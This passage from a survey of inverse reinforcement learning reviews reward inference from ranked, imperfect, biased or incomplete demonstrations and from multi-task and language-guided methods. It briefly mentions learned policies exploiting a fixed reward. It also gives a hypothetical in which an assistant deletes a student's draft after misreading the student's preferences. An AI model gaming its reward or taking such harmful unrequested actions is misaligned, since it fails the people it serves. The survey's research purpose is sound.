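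Bayesian REX can be used to look for such faults before anyone relies on the reward. It trains a network to summarise each situation in 64 features, then samples many sets of weights that fit the ranking. Checking a candidate reward only requires computing its total for each of the 12 recorded runs, so a laptop can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes. Ordinary Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours of training for each sample, because it must find the best policy every time.

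Brown and colleagues assessed each policy by calculating its total reward under every sampled reward function. They reported the average and the 5th percentile, a pessimistic estimate that 95 per cent of the totals exceed.

| Policy | True score | Average prediction | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider: partly trained program | 2,587 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider: doing nothing | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
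| Breakout: partly trained program | 41 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout: doing nothing | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Breakout: policy trained on the most probable reward | 401 | 98.2 | −370.2 |

In Beam Rider, a player who does nothing survives until the emulator stops the game after about 100,000 steps. The average predicted reward is only about 0.001 per step, but over that many steps it adds up to more than the real player's total. Some sampled reward functions give each step a small negative value, so the problem shows up in the 5th percentile of the predicted total.

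In Breakout, the 5th percentile was also low for the best policy. That policy destroyed bricks in the upper rows, which no recorded player had reached, so the ranking contained no evidence that hitting them was good. A low 5th percentile therefore means that the recordings leave the policy's value uncertain, and a person still has to check whether the policy is bad. Brown and colleagues added one run of the best policy and one of the idle policy, ranking the best first and the idle one last. The 5th percentile rose to 289 for the best policy and fell to −13.5 for the idle one.

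The warning does not always appear. In Seaquest, doing nothing had a high average and a high 5th percentile, and only adding a ranked recording of it corrected the prediction. The estimates are reliable only if the 64 features include what matters and the ranking is accurate.

Another test held the length of play constant. Someone played Beam Rider for 1,000 steps in each of four ways: well, badly, only pretending to attack, and deliberately flying into enemy fire. The average predictions were 12.4, 10.7, 8.4 and 6.6, in the same order as the true scores, so this reward reflected more than survival.

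### Many imperfect demonstrators and no ranking

A ranking cannot help when demonstrators are equally good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward and that the learner knows, for each demonstrator, an upper limit ε on their regret under that reward. It makes no assumption about how their mistakes arise.

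The learner keeps every reward r that respects all the limits:

max over d of (r·d) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every demonstrator k.

Here dₖ lists the share of time, with later steps discounted, that demonstrator k spends on each state-action pair, and d ranges over all such lists that a policy could produce. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, which gives ε a fixed scale. If the best policy under a candidate reward would earn 0.5 and a demonstrator's behaviour earns 0.2, the gap is 0.3, so a learner with a limit of 0.1 for that demonstrator discards the candidate. With ε = 0, the rule reduces to Ng and Russell's requirement that the demonstrator be optimal.

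If the limits are correct, the true reward stays in the set, and a new demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set is certain to shrink if the limit ε is smaller than the share of time the new demonstrator spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier demonstrators covered 100 pairs and a new one spends 20 per cent of the time elsewhere, this guarantee requires ε to be below 0.002. A demonstrator may still shrink the set when ε is larger.

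Kim and colleagues give two guarantees about the rewards that remain. The first is that if some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour is close to the best policy's and their limits are small, the best policy is close to optimal under every remaining reward. The second doesn't require a good demonstrator, but for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to exclude it. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error, however small the bound in the first guarantee becomes.

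A constant reward still fits, as it does with an optimal demonstrator. So among the rewards that fit, the learner picks the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad, such as random movement.

In the first experiment, a 20-by-20 grid contained 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one. Each supplied 100 recordings of 40 moves. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the inferred reward. With their method, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method rewards whatever the demonstrators do often, and most of them walked past most of the portals.

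The second experiment trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems that required up to five software tools. Each artificial demonstrator used one tool correctly and made dummy calls to the rest. When trained on one demonstrator, the model preferred the correct answer to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time, rising to 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

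All of this depends on setting the limits correctly. If someone sets a limit of 0.1 for a demonstrator whose true regret is 0.15, the learner discards the true reward, and more recordings cannot recover it. If the limits are too generous, misleading rewards remain. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But a person who can tell which of two players is better may not know how far either falls short of the best possible play.

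## Demonstrators who are biased or know more than the recording shows

Someone sets out for lunch and ends up at a vegetarian café. They take a long route past a noodle shop, which is closed, although a shorter route to the café passes a doughnut shop. Perhaps they wanted noodles, did not know the shop was closed, and settled for the café. Or perhaps they wanted the café all along and avoided the doughnut shop because they knew they would give in. Both explanations fit the same path, but noodles are their favourite only in the first.

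The learner avoids this problem when someone ranks the poor recordings, because that person has already judged how well each one turned out. Without a ranking, the learner needs a model of how people act on what they want, given their beliefs and habits. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that infers people's wants, beliefs and habits together. Each candidate explanation combines a reward function, a belief about which shops are open, an amount of random noise and a way of discounting the future.

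The discounting can be hyperbolic, which means dividing a reward at delay d by 1 + kd. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow counts as $55 and loses to $100 today. Seen from a month away, $110 on day 31 counts as $3.44 and beats $100 on day 30, which counts as $3.23. Such a person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes. In the same way, a person who doesn't foresee their change of preference takes the short route and ends up eating doughnuts, while one who does foresee it takes the long way round.

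For the walk past the noodle shop, the learner's conclusions about the walker's reward and beliefs depend on each other. The walker probably likes noodles a lot if they thought the shop was open, but the learner can infer nothing about noodles from the walk if they knew it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain this walk and a similar one, their three leading explanations were the same as the model's.

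Another test showed a walker choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café, while a model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people, 54 per cent judged that the walker preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to give the model much support. Agreement with human judges also does not show that the judges are right.

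### Any reward can explain any behaviour

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner can infer without any assumptions about how people plan. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Even given the person's whole policy, a learner cannot rule out any reward function, because each one can be paired with a planner that produces that policy. For example, the planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that policy.

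Watching the person in more environments does not solve this. Recordings from a corridor with swapped buttons can distinguish two rewards only if the learner knows how the person plans in both corridors. The possible loss is large because, whatever the learner does, its regret is at least half the worst possible under some reward it cannot rule out.

Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The walker might want nothing and follow this route regardless. They might earn a point for each step of exactly this route and always take the best immediate reward, or lose a point for each such step and always take the worst. A program for any of these needs only a description of the route and a few extra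 lines. Any other explanation must also reproduce the route, so its program can't be much shorter.

A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the person's biases. For example, irrelevant numbers can change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this step but do not prove it. They do prove that simplicity cannot separate the true reward from its exact opposite. If a person seeks the best outcome under one reward, someone who seeks the worst outcome under the negative of that reward behaves identically, and describing the second person takes only two extra minus signs. (The proof needs a programming language in which such small edits are short, which seems a mild requirement.)

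So the learner needs beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable planning. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and see some hope of supplying them. People routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Which assumptions restore the inference

Economists have the same problem when they try to infer beliefs and preferences together. Rawat and Rust point out that in a world with 25 states and 4 actions, a complete policy supplies only 75 independent numbers. A person's beliefs about where each action leads consist of 2,500 probabilities, and the rewards must also be inferred.

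The usual solution is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The economist can then estimate the beliefs from recorded outcomes and infer only the reward. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption, and add that IRL methods which learn directly from recorded transitions make it implicitly. Even with this assumption, the economist must restrict the reward, for instance by assuming a known reward for one action in every state. If that assumed reward is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

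Researchers can also assume a reward and infer the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that servers want only to win the game. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affects their chances of winning. They concluded that distorted beliefs explain why the servers play less than optimally. But Rawat and Rust point out that there is still little work on telling mistaken beliefs apart from an inability to plan.

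Restricting the kind of decision also helps. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) covers people who make separate yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where the only preference to infer is how they trade off two types of mistake. A learner can then identify the exact preference even if the person decides suboptimally, and more uncertain cases make this easier. Suppose a doctor treats patients with a 20 per cent chance of disease but not those with a 15 per cent chance. A consistent doctor must then consider a missed case between 4 and 5.7 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Decisions about patients who are obviously ill or healthy would reveal almost nothing about this trade-off.

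### Learning a bias from thousands of policies

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a learner can learn a demonstrator's unknown bias from data. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to distinguish a reward from its opposite, so they also assumed either that the learner knows the true reward in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

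The demonstrators were programs moving around random 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried a positive or negative reward and any move could slip sideways. There were six kinds:

- an optimal planner
- a hyperbolic discounter who does not foresee temptation
- a hyperbolic discounter who does
- a short-sighted planner who misses distant rewards
- an overconfident planner who underestimates the risk of slipping
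- an underconfident planner who overestimates it

Each also had a noisy version that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators.

The learner modeled the demonstrator with a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The network's structure imitates value iteration, the standard step-by-step method for calculating how good each state is. Training can either hold the rewards fixed and adjust the network until its output matches the demonstrated policies, so that it learns the demonstrator's bias, or hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

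The first version of the learner trained the network on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 others. The second had 8,000 policies and no known rewards. It trained the network on 7,000 simulated optimal policies, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward by the percentage of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would collect by following it. The table averages their results over the six noise-free and the six noisy demonstrators.

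| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Noise-free | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumed optimal | 87 | 47 |
| Network, assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 |
| Network, bias learned with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Network, bias learned without known rewards | 87 | 86 |
| Exact calculation, no bias | 96 | 48 |

Learning the bias was the safer choice when the type of demonstrator was unknown. But when demonstrators were noise-free, it did no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest this is because even a biased demonstrator usually reaches the best square eventually, which is enough to reveal that square's location.

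They conclude that the network's errors reduce performance far more than learning the bias improves it. The left column supports this, since an exact calculation that ignored bias beat every network. The right column doesn't, because there the exact calculation scored 48, while the methods that learned the bias scored 92 and 86. The exact calculation scored low because it was built for almost flawless choices. One that allowed for noise might have done much better, but they did not test one.

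The second version needed the assumption of near-optimality. Without the initial training on optimal policies, the inferred rewards yielded about 3 per cent of the maximum. Yet the learner without that training was the best at predicting moves in rearranged grids. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of moves correctly, while no other version exceeded 64 per cent. This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, in which a model predicts behaviour well but has a useless reward.

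The 7,000 policies contain at least 686,000 decisions, because each complete policy gives an action for every open square and at least 98 of the 196 squares were open. No real person could supply that many. Shah and colleagues kept the number of policies fixed, so their results don't show how few would be enough. People probably don't have the same bias in every task. The first version also needs thousands of tasks where someone already knows the reward.

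### How accurate must the model of the person be?

No model of a person is perfect, so it matters how much a small error in the model distorts the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. They measure the model's error as its divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability.

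The worst-case result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recordings and any model of human behaviour, there is a possible person who behaves as closely to the model as one likes, but for whom the learner infers a reward with a squared error more than half the largest possible. To construct this person, Hong and colleagues change the probabilities only at the exact actions in the recordings. If the driver steered at 12.3 degrees, they change the probability of that angle and leave nearby angles almost unchanged. This barely affects the driver's overall behaviour, but the learner infers the reward from exactly those recorded actions. Real people don't have biases tailored to the recordings, and Hong and colleagues think this case is unlikely in practice.

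The reassuring result rules out such spikes:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model.

The average covers only states that the person visits. The constant c measures how sharply the probability of an action falls as the reward weights move away from the best fit. It must be above zero for both the person and the model, a condition Hong and colleagues call strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate gets better. They found this condition plausible for many natural biases, though they give a simple navigation task that violates it. In gridworlds and a lunar landing game, with both simulated biases and human data, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

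Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. In their driving example, a rational driver stays behind the car in front whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they care about speed and stays put if they don't. A learner that knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore tell the two preferences apart.

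They tested this in 20 small random environments with 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew exactly which bias the simulated person had. Every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had at least one strength at which 30 recorded steps revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of rational behaviour. Excessive optimism was the most informative bias when each was at its best setting. Many other settings made inference harder, especially the extreme ones.

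When the learner instead treated a biased person as merely noisy, the result could be worse than keeping the prior. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. An observer who wrongly explains this as a weakness for short-term pleasure may conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. An assistant trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

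The findings are compatible because how much a person's behaviour reveals about the reward is separate from how well the learner can interpret it. A bias adds information when it makes behaviour respond more strongly to the reward, but the learner can use that information only if its model of the person is close to correct. In Chan and colleagues' best cases the model was exact, so it caused no error. In their worst cases the model was far from the person's behaviour, and Hong and colleagues' bound allows large errors there. Between these extremes, Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but only roughly the right strength still beat the noisy-rational model, as the bound would suggest. The constant c in the bound also tends to be large where behaviour responds strongly to the reward, and a larger c means that a given error in the model causes less error in the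 inferred reward.

A cruder correction can help when nobody knows the type of bias. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) reports that overestimating a person's rationality (β) can make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β to real data for each type of feedback improved the results, even when people's mistakes were systematic rather than random.

### When the recording leaves something out

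Behaviour can also look irrational because the recording omits something the person saw. Suppose doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly 25 per cent of the time.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to estimate how much information might be missing from the recorded data. They assume that the experts acted almost optimally. Their method first infers one reward function from that data in the usual way and freezes it. It then adds a separate adjustment to the reward for each trajectory, just large enough to make that trajectory's actions look close to optimal. Each adjustment is a set of bumps at points in the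 space of recorded observations. A bump raises or lowers the reward of particular actions near its point, and a penalty keeps the bumps few and small. The average total size of the adjustments is the measure of missing information.

Benac and colleagues tested this on navigation tasks and a simulator of cancer treatment, with 500 expert trajectories each. They also used records of 1,684 real intensive-care admissions, in which clinicians decided each hour whether to treat low blood pressure with fluids, drugs, both or neither. In each domain they varied which information was missing. The table shows how often the model's choice matched the expert's. For navigation, it includes only the places where the hidden information mattered.

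| Task and what the learner saw | Ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two independent hidden facts | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer, all but one weak feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer, time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care, all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care, time and weak features | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
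| Intensive care, time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The sizes grow when the learner loses useful features and barely change when it gains useless ones, as a measure of missing information should. When a single hidden fact controlled two decisions, the size was still only 1.1, about the same as for one decision.

The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because each adjustment is fitted to the same decisions it explains. In intensive care, an admission has 120 adjustable numbers and only about 60 recorded steps. The method also doesn't separate missing observations from mistakes. If a tired doctor picks the wrong drug, the adjustment attributes the choice to information missing from the recording. The 5.63 that remains with all recorded features could reflect bedside impressions, differences between doctors or errors. The method doesn't correct the shared reward either, which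 still comes from the incomplete data. It is best used as a warning about how far to trust a dataset.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists attribute the randomness in the Boltzmann formula to things that the person sees and the observer doesn't. On this reading, the person makes no mistakes. But the standard model assumes that these hidden influences are drawn independently at every step. That assumption can fail in medicine, because a patient's condition, and whatever a doctor has noticed about it, can last for hours or days. The operators' pauses in the robot-hand recordings raise the same problem.

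### More recordings of misled people

A learner with the wrong model of a person settles on the reward whose predictions come closest to the recorded choices. More recordings increase its confidence in that reward, whether or not the reward is correct. Hong and colleagues' bound has no term for the number of demonstrations because it compares the inferred reward with the one the learner would infer from the same recordings using the right model.

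Suppose many visitors to a town have the same tastes. A meal at the café is worth 1 to them, noodles are worth 2, and both places are equally far away. Because of an outdated listing, the visitors believe the noodle shop is open only half the time. A wasted trip is worth nothing, so they value both trips at 1, and half of them go to each place. The shop is always open, and an observer assumes that the visitors know this. With β = 1, the observer concludes that noodles are worth 1.

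After ten visitors, the observer's 95 per cent interval for the value of noodles runs from about −0.2 to 2.2, which still includes the true value of 2. After 100 visitors it runs from 0.6 to 1.4, and after 10,000 from 0.96 to 1.04. The observer's model predicts the visitors' choices perfectly, so testing it on new visitors would not reveal the error.

An observer who treats the visitors' belief as unknown avoids the false confidence but still can't determine the value of noodles. The even split shows only that this value, multiplied by the chance visitors give of the shop being open, equals 1. Noodles could be worth 1 to people who are certain it is open, or 10 to people who give it one chance in ten. More visitors with the same listing would make the estimate of the product more precise but wouldn't separate the two factors. A hundred visitors who could see an "open" sign would be far more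 useful. About 73 would choose noodles, which would put the value between roughly 1.6 and 2.4.

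## Using related tasks and written instructions to need fewer demonstrations

A learner with few demonstrations of a task has to get the missing information elsewhere. Demonstrations of similar tasks may already exist, and the demonstrator can often say in a sentence what matters. How much these sources help depends on whether the earlier tasks resemble the new one and whether the learner interprets the sentence correctly.

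Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, studied a robot that has between 2 and 25 demonstrations of a new task and 200 of each of several related tasks, but can practise only the new one. They call this few-shot IRL with multi-task demonstrations. The situation is realistic because recordings of a robot cleaning many different rooms may still be available when nobody can rebuild those rooms for practice. In the new task, the table, the object and the arm may all start in new positions on each attempt, and a few demonstrations cannot cover every combination.

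### A reward in two parts

The first part of the reward is a discriminator that takes a whole demonstration as an extra input alongside the state-action pair. Its output d is the probability that the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. During training, a pair counts as a match if it comes from the same task as the demonstration, and as a mismatch if it comes from a different task. Any pair produced by the learner also counts as a mismatch.

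In one test, the new task was to stack a purple block on a blue one. The related tasks were purple on green, black on blue, and green on white. All four show what grasping and stacking look like, and the differences between them show that the choice of blocks matters.

A discriminator gives little guidance once the learner has dropped the block somewhere no recording covers, because every action there may look equally wrong. The second part, p, therefore estimates how far a state is from the nearest state an expert would visit. Training raises p in every state the learner visits, but p must be 0 in demonstrated states and can exceed its value in the next state by at most 0.001. If the learner once got back to a demonstrated state in 20 moves, p at the starting point can be at most 0.02. If it later finds a shorter way back, the limit falls.

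The reward for a move from s to s′ is

r(s, a, s′) = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)].

Liu and Zhang set λ to 100, so a move that brings the learner one step closer to the expert's states earns a reward of 0.1, while d adds between 0 and 1. If we ignore discounting, the second term is potential shaping with −λp as the potential, so it should guide the learner without changing which behaviour is best. The learner therefore gets almost all of its information about the goal from d.

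The discriminator also influences p. When d is above 0.8 or 0.9 (depending on the task) for one of the learner's own moves, training treats that state as if it came from an expert. This lets p lead towards good states that appear in no demonstration of the new task, but p will also lead towards bad states that the discriminator wrongly scores above the threshold.

### Nine tasks with 2 to 25 demonstrations

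Liu and Zhang tested the method on a maze, block stacking and seven tasks for a simulated robot arm. It succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the best of nine other methods picked separately for each task. The best single alternative, a form of behavioural cloning that also used the related tasks, averaged 40.7 per cent. The table shows five of the tasks.

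| Task | Demonstrations | Liu and Zhang | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 94.1% | 96.0% |
| Open a drawer | 5 | 94.1% | 66.4% |
| Slide a plate back | 5 | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% |
| Stack blocks | 25 | 61.6% | 25.9% |

Some of these leads are uncertain, because each figure comes from only five training runs. For locking a door, the method's 95 per cent interval is about 26 to 89 per cent, which includes the best alternative's 52 per cent.

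Having fewer demonstrations worsened results on some tasks but not all. Success at locking a door rose as demonstrations increased from 5 to 25, while five were enough for 80 per cent success at pressing the button. In block stacking and plate sliding, success soon levelled off at around 60 per cent as demonstrations were added. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method averaged 85 per cent on five tasks, against 70 per cent for three simpler methods. Liu and Zhang no longer saw a clear advantage at that point.

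They also tested the method with parts removed. Either half of the reward helped on its own, but the two together did best. Without the related tasks, the full method did about as well as p alone in most environments, so the discriminator was useful mainly because of what it learned from other tasks. In block stacking, increasing the number of tasks in the dataset from two to four raised success, but going from four to eight did not.

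A rival method, which froze a similar discriminator before practice began, averaged only 14.6 per cent. Liu and Zhang attribute this to policies exploiting the fixed reward, as Ibarz and colleagues' learners had done. Liu and Zhang's discriminator keeps training as the learner improves, but the finished reward cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch, and being able to do that is one of the main reasons to infer a reward.

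The small number of demonstrations also excludes the recordings of other tasks, which made up most of the data. In the maze, the method used 2 recordings of the new task and 600 of the others, and for each robot-arm task it used 2,000 recordings of ten other tasks. Scripted programs produced all the recordings, so the results don't show how the method would handle the pauses and changes of pace in human ones.

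### What earlier methods shared between tasks

Earlier work mostly used meta-learning, which trains a learner on many tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. Researchers call this meta-IRL when the learner is inferring a reward.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the simpler approach of inferring a separate reward for each task while penalising each reward's distance from the average across tasks. In a 9-by-9 grid, one demonstrator liked silver squares, another liked gold, and a third liked both. All three felt the same about dirt, grass and lava. Given 1,000 trajectories from each of two demonstrators, the learner needed only one or two trajectories from the remaining demonstrator to find a nearly optimal policy, while an ordinary learner needed at least 50.

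Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network's initial weights so that a few updates on a few demonstrations of any training task gave a reward that also fitted other demonstrations of that task. In simulated houses, five demonstrations of a new fetch-and-carry task then led to success 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent when the initial weights were random. When the task was only to find an object or a room, the figures were 90.7 and 87.9 per cent. In a simpler two-dimensional world, the advantage disappeared at about 20 demonstrations.

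*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trains one reward network for all tasks. A second network converts a single demonstration into a short code for the task, which the reward network takes as an input. An extra training term makes the reward depend on the code. The inferred rewards still worked after a change in dynamics. After a barrier in a maze was moved, a new policy trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4, while policies that copied the demonstration scored about −29.

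| Method | What the tasks share | Demonstrations of a new task | Access to training environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Habryka | An average reward | 1 or 2 | Known dynamics, same grid for every task |
| Xu and colleagues | A network's initial weights | 5 in the houses | Known dynamics of every training environment |
| Yu and colleagues | A reward network that reads a task code | 1 | 14 to 32 million steps of simulated practice |
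| Liu and Zhang | A discriminator that reads a demonstration | 2 to 25 | None, but much practice on the new task |

The earlier methods need fewer demonstrations of the new task partly because they have more access to the old tasks. Yu and colleagues' method averaged only 11.0 per cent in Liu and Zhang's tests, even with access to the related environments. But Liu and Zhang gave every method a fixed amount of training, which they say was too little for meta-learning. Their own method and most of the others also started from a cloned policy.

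### When related tasks mislead

Using knowledge from old tasks can make a learner perform worse than using none, which researchers call negative transfer. *Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023), a review, calls the problem under-investigated in robotics and gives the example of a drone that flew worse with a model learned on a physically different drone than with a basic controller that did not use the model.

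Xu and colleagues also tried ordinary pre-training, which optimises the network's weights for average performance across the training tasks rather than for quick adaptation. After five demonstrations of a new fetch-and-carry task, the pre-trained network succeeded 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent for a network trained from scratch. The gap was larger in houses that were not used in training (38.3 against 48.1 per cent).

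The same thing seems to have happened to some of the cloning methods in Liu and Zhang's comparison. Compared with cloning the new task alone, training on related tasks raised one method's success at opening a drawer from 30.5 to 57.2 per cent, but lowered it from 53.6 to 15.4 per cent in the maze and from 22.0 to 0.4 per cent in block stacking. The related tasks in the maze led to other goals, so the policy may have learned to head for those.

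Gleave and Habryka's results suggest that treating tasks as too similar is part of the problem. When they inferred one reward from all the recordings combined, it worked for the demonstrator who liked both metals but never led to a positive score for those who liked only one. Even with separate rewards, both a strong and a weak pull towards the average made the results erratic when demonstrations were few, so someone has to choose the strength to suit the tasks. By 20 demonstrations, the choice hardly mattered.

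*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact condition for when some people's choices can help predict another's. Its method applies to many people who act in the same environment with different rewards, such as commuters who care to different degrees about speed, cost and crowding. If a train line closes, a planner needs to know how each commuter would choose at stations they have never used. The method assumes that everyone's choices are mixtures of a few shared patterns. Other people's choices at a station can then fill the gap, provided that those people differ enough to reveal every pattern. If only commuters who care about speed use a station, more recordings of them will not show how someone who dislikes crowds would choose there.

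They tested this by deleting recordings from the people who revealed most about one pattern in certain places. The errors grew mainly in that pattern, and grew more than when they deleted the same number of other recordings. With 128 simulated users of a recommendation service and 500 decisions from each, the inferred rewards correlated at 0.78 with the true ones in situations a user had never met. Inferring each user's reward separately gave 0.18, and pooling everyone's data into a single reward also did poorly. All the data were synthetic, so we don't yet know whether real people's choices fit a few shared patterns this well.

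### A coincidence that looks like the goal

Related tasks don't help if every demonstration contains the same misleading coincidence. Suppose a person shows a robot how to carry a mug across a desk, and each time swings the arm to the right to avoid a laptop that has a cup beside it. The demonstrations fit a reward for avoiding laptops, but they also fit one for avoiding cups or one for keeping to the right side of the desk. If someone later moves the laptop to the right, a robot that learned to keep right will carry the mug over it.

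In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) produced this failure in a simple test. They moved a robot arm away from a laptop that had a cup next to it, and trained four models on the recorded movements. All four learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had stood, rather than the laptop itself. The researchers then kept the arm's path fixed and moved the laptop out of its way. Since nothing else changed, only the laptop could explain the correction, and one of the four models learned roughly the right rule.

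Small sets of recordings make such coincidences likely. If there are 13 irrelevant yes-or-no details, each with an even chance of matching the relevant one in any recording, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will match in all of the first five recordings. After ten, the chance is just over 1 per cent. But this assumes that the details vary independently. If all the recordings come from one desk where nobody ever moves the cup, the coincidence remains however many recordings there are.

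Testing the reward on further recordings from the same desk would not reveal the mistake. Similarly, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that rewards learned from preference labels on three benchmark tasks predicted new labels accurately but led to poor behaviour when a policy optimised them, even with large amounts of data.

If the recordings come from several places, the learner can favour a reward that explains them all in the same way, since a coincidence on one desk may be absent from another. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) built a method on this principle in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, and policies trained on its rewards performed better when the dynamics changed.

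The learner can also ask for more demonstrations. Like Merker and colleagues' learner, the robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) first works out which features the person controlled carefully. These vary little across demonstrations, while features the person neglected vary widely, even if they matter. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. These requests recovered the reward better than random ones. But the robot could fail to ask about the cup, because the arm's distance from the cup varies as little as its distance from the laptop.

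### Letting a language model mark what to ignore

The instruction "stay away from the laptop" would rule out the cup immediately. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model's general knowledge in this way. The language model suggests features that might explain the demonstrations, ordinary IRL assigns them weights, and the two steps repeat.

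In the tests for *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm hands over a mug, and 19 numbers describe the positions of the arm and the objects around it. For each demonstration, a language model reads the person's own instruction and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "stay away from the laptop", it should keep the three coordinates of the robot's hand and the three of the laptop, and mark the other 13 as irrelevant.

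Training then changes each irrelevant number at random and penalises the reward model if its output changes:

loss = misfit to the demonstrations + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|.

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if not, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state after a random change to that number. For example, a reward that depended on a person's position would be penalized whenever the instruction was only about the laptop.

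Hwang and colleagues trained one reward model on 40 simulated people's preferences, such as keeping the mug close to the table or away from the laptop. After some further training, they tested it on 30 new preferences by measuring how often it gave the better of two movements a higher reward. Five demonstrations per preference were enough for good results. An ordinary method that received the same instructions but no marks needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

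They also tested the method on a real robot arm, using 1,200 recordings of two experts guiding the arm by hand. The movements that the method's inferred reward rated highest had 44.8 per cent less regret than those of the ordinary method. With perfect marks in place of the language model's, the reduction was 59.4 per cent, so errors in the language model's marks reduced the benefit.

### When the learner misreads the instruction

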